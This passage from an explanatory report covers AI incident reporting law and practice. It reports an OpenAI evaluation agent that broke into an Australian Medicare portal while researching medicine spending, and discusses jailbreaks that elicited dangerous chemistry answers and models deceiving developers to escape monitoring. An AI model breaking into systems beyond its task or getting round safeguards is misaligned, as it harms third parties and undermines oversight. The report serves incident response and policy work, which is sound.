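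Teams should also agree beforehand when reporting will end, as the instructions for ICS 209 advise. The form has a box for marking a report as final. For a jailbreak, the team could move to daily reports once the permanent fix is live everywhere, and issue the final one when the incident meets its closing criteria. The final report should name whoever is responsible for any remaining work, such as watching the most worrying accounts, because there will be no later report to remind them.

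## Who outside the company must be told, and how soon?

Situation reports mostly go to people inside the company, but outsiders may have to act too. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company needs to fix the vulnerability. Another developer may need to check whether a jailbreak used in an incident also works on its own model. Few AI laws require a developer to warn either of them. The laws mostly require developers to notify governments, and usually only after serious harm.

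### The legal duties

The table lists the main AI-specific duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use |
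| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | When the developer determines that one has occurred | 72 hours | A designated state office | The same four items |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
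| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The model's direct or indirect involvement in a serious incident | When the developer becomes aware of that involvement | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | The harm, the chain of events, the model and the response |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | A first report may be incomplete |

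The California duty comes from *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days, and IRMI lists the contents of a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo by the governor on when the 72 hours begin. The memo described an amendment the legislature had yet to pass, so a developer should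 check the final wording.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Article 73 covers uses such as screening job applicants, but usually not ordinary chatbots. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

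The United States doesn't appear to have a general federal duty to report AI incidents. If one is introduced, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow it instead of the state's rule, as long as it is at least as strict.

The penalties for failing to report an incident are small and unlikely to deter a company that badly wants to hide one. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of its revenue. New York uses the same revenue threshold and can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

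### Is the invented jailbreak reportable?

At hour 18 of the hypothetical jailbreak, the answers still seem to add little to what attackers can already find, and the team knows of nobody who has been harmed. None of the duties in the table applies, so the developer could legally choose not to tell any authority. The number of people using a jailbreak doesn't make it reportable under any of these rules.

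Now suppose the answers were much worse. On day 5, someone follows the chatbot's instructions and releases a poisonous gas in a European railway station, killing one person and seriously injuring 60. On day 7, the police show the developer the attacker's conversations. If New York's law is in force and the developer has signed the EU Code, the deadlines are:

| Duty | Latest time | What the team may still not know |
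|---|---|---|
| California, if another attack seems imminent | Day 8 | Whether anyone else got the same instructions |
| New York | Day 12, if the team takes two days to determine that the event qualifies | How many dangerous answers the model gave |
| EU Code, because of the death | Day 17 | Whether a variant of the technique still gets past the fix |
| California, if no further attack seems imminent | Day 22 | What happened in the conversations that the developer doesn't store |

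The team might not know whether it has anything to report in California. The state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so specialists would have to search books and websites to be sure. Comparing the model with rival chatbots, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, wouldn't settle the question, so a jailbreak with no capability gain on Anthropic's scale could still be reportable.

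California's definition also doesn't list hacking advice that a person then uses, although it includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If the attacker had used a jailbroken chatbot to help shut down a hospital, the California duty would arguably not apply, even if patients died. Under the EU Code, the developer would have two days to report if the disruption was serious and irreversible.

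The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and all of these except a model deceiving its developer involve harm that has already happened. Read literally, the rule wouldn't require a developer to warn anyone if it saw the gas attack being planned on day 4. The developer should still call the police, but a response plan that lists only legal duties could leave this out.

### Should the first report be fast or complete?

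The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring a finished root-cause analysis or impact assessment by the deadline will produce unreliable reports or overburden the people writing them. The concern is reasonable for AI because its failures are often hard to trace. Unreliable reports also waste recipients' time, and an authority that gets hundreds of them may take longer to notice an important one.

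The case for early notice is that other people are exposed until they are told. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's figure in a secondhand report, and it can't be true of every flaw. But if it is roughly right for some, telling a victim within 72 hours may be too late.

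Much of the disagreement goes away if the first report doesn't have to explain the cause. Three hours into the hypothetical jailbreak incident, the team can report in a few sentences that a technique works, which model it affects and when the post appeared. It can add the rest as it learns more.

The laws adopt this compromise to different degrees. California's four required items don't include a cause, and a developer that learns more can choose to file an amended report. A company that has signed the EU Code must update its first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root-cause analysis can wait for these later reports. Article 73 similarly allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The Forum's warning therefore applies more to badly designed deadlines than to the short ones in these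 laws.

When the countdown to a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A developer may discover evidence of an incident before it can determine whether the incident must be reported. If checking takes a month, a deadline 72 hours after the determination falls later than one 15 days after the discovery. A law could prevent this delay by starting the countdown when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident.

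### The Medicare breach

In 2026 an Australian government agency waited a month for OpenAI to finish this kind of checking. OpenAI had asked the agent responsible, which was not a product on sale, to research public spending on medicines in an internal evaluation. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the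 non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's private or financial data.

OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told Services Australia on September 10, 84 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened that period. OpenAI told the Australian government that it spent the other 30 days "validating and investigating the facts".

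OpenAI needed to do some checking first, because wrongly blaming its own agent would have sent government staff looking for an intruder who didn't exist. But a month's delay is hard to justify. OpenAI could have told the agency on August 12 that an agent appeared to have entered the portal, said when it happened, and promised details later. The agency could then have checked the report against its own logs.

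The notice was also easy to miss. OpenAI emailed it at 2:42 am to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described the incident as a "security vulnerability". The email was fairly informative. It explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, listed what the model had read, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

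The government then added to the delay. Staff began checking the flaw on Monday, September 14, and the next day they confirmed it and told the national signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's email. The government's systems also hadn't detected the breach in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

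A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security operations centre would probably have saved more than a day. A developer can't know every agency's number, but it can keep contacts for national cyber security bodies and ask them to find the right person. It should treat a notice as undelivered until somebody replies.

OpenAI apologised and said it would set up an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on September 29. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response had not been good enough. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its first responses "fell short".

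Kwon also said that real-time monitoring had let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is OpenAI's own account, and a fresh alert is easier to verify than a two-month-old run, but the 48-hour notice still suggests that a month was far longer than necessary.

The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under the California or New York laws even if it had happened there, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The published facts don't seem to fit the only remaining trigger, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The case is a good argument for notifying victims quickly, but a shorter reporting deadline in either state wouldn't have helped.

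Australia had no such duty either. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure was entirely up to the companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

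The government didn't publish the review's findings, so the public still has no official judgement on why OpenAI waited. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, because otherwise a developer that finds an old breach in its own records has a reason not to disclose it.

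The parliamentary inquiry went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would help if a company knew about an incident and didn't want to disclose it. But the experts might not have found the Medicare breach any sooner, since OpenAI itself took almost two months.

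### Warning other developers

Warning other developers quickly also matters, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on theirs. If the technique in this invented example spreads as fast on a rival's chatbot as it has on the team's own, a rival warned at hour 3 instead of hour 12 could start work when one-eighth as many people were using the technique.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025 provides a channel for such warnings. It covers vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, which makes it easier for a company to share a weakness with its rivals. For example, recipients could use a competitor's report of a jailbreak to improve their own classifiers or to generate training examples that address the weakness.

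The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has so far piloted it with six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements but gives no examples or response times. It wants to add other companies, but until xAI and the Chinese developers of open-weight models join, a response team needs its own contacts at those companies.

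A public disclosure can also prompt other developers to search their records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Other developers can search more effectively when a disclosure describes precisely what the agents did.

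### Victims, cloud companies and customers

The victim of an intrusion needs the most detail. A useful first notice includes the time of the access, the addresses the agent connected from, the route it took, the files and credentials it touched, and a person to call. There is little reason to withhold any of this, because the victim can't fix a vulnerability without knowing where it is.

Cloud companies that resell the model need to know the technique itself so they can test their copies, search any logs they hold and install the fix. They should hear about it at about the same time as the developer's operations staff, so users can't get around a block by switching platforms.

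Business customers mostly need to know what will change for them. In the invented jailbreak example, a company whose app depends on file uploads needs to know by hour 15 that the developer may turn uploads off at hour 18.5. It doesn't need the wording of the jailbreak. But if the company runs a chatbot for its own users and keeps the only logs, the developer may have to give the company's security staff enough detail to search those logs for the jailbreak.

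Ordinary users usually need even less information: which feature is unavailable, when the developer will next update them, and whether they need to do anything. Suppose the developer sent 100,000 users a notice that included the wording posted on the forum, and 1% of them tried it. That would add 1,000 people to the 1,300 accounts already found. Although the technique is already public, most of those 100,000 users would never have visited the forum.

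The developer should be more careful about disclosing a jailbreak that only one researcher knows. It can tell other developers and cloud companies under an agreement, and wait to publish anything about how the jailbreak works until a fix is live on every platform. Even a vague public warning could prompt people to look for the jailbreak, so the developer should issue one only if it has a reason to, such as steps users can take to protect themselves.

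A developer can tell the public about an incident while withholding the method. It can say that a technique got a model to give dangerous chemistry answers, how many accounts used the technique and what it has done about those accounts, without publishing any prompts.

Reports to governments need similar care. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering the risks. The reporting law requires only a short, plain description, so a working jailbreak doesn't belong on the form. If officials need to test the jailbreak, the developer can send it separately to the testers.

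The developer and the victim should also agree on when to go public. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A victim may need a few days to repair its systems before the announcement, which could attract other attackers to the same flaw. The agreement should set a latest date, because a victim may want to delay out of embarrassment while others remain exposed to the same problem.
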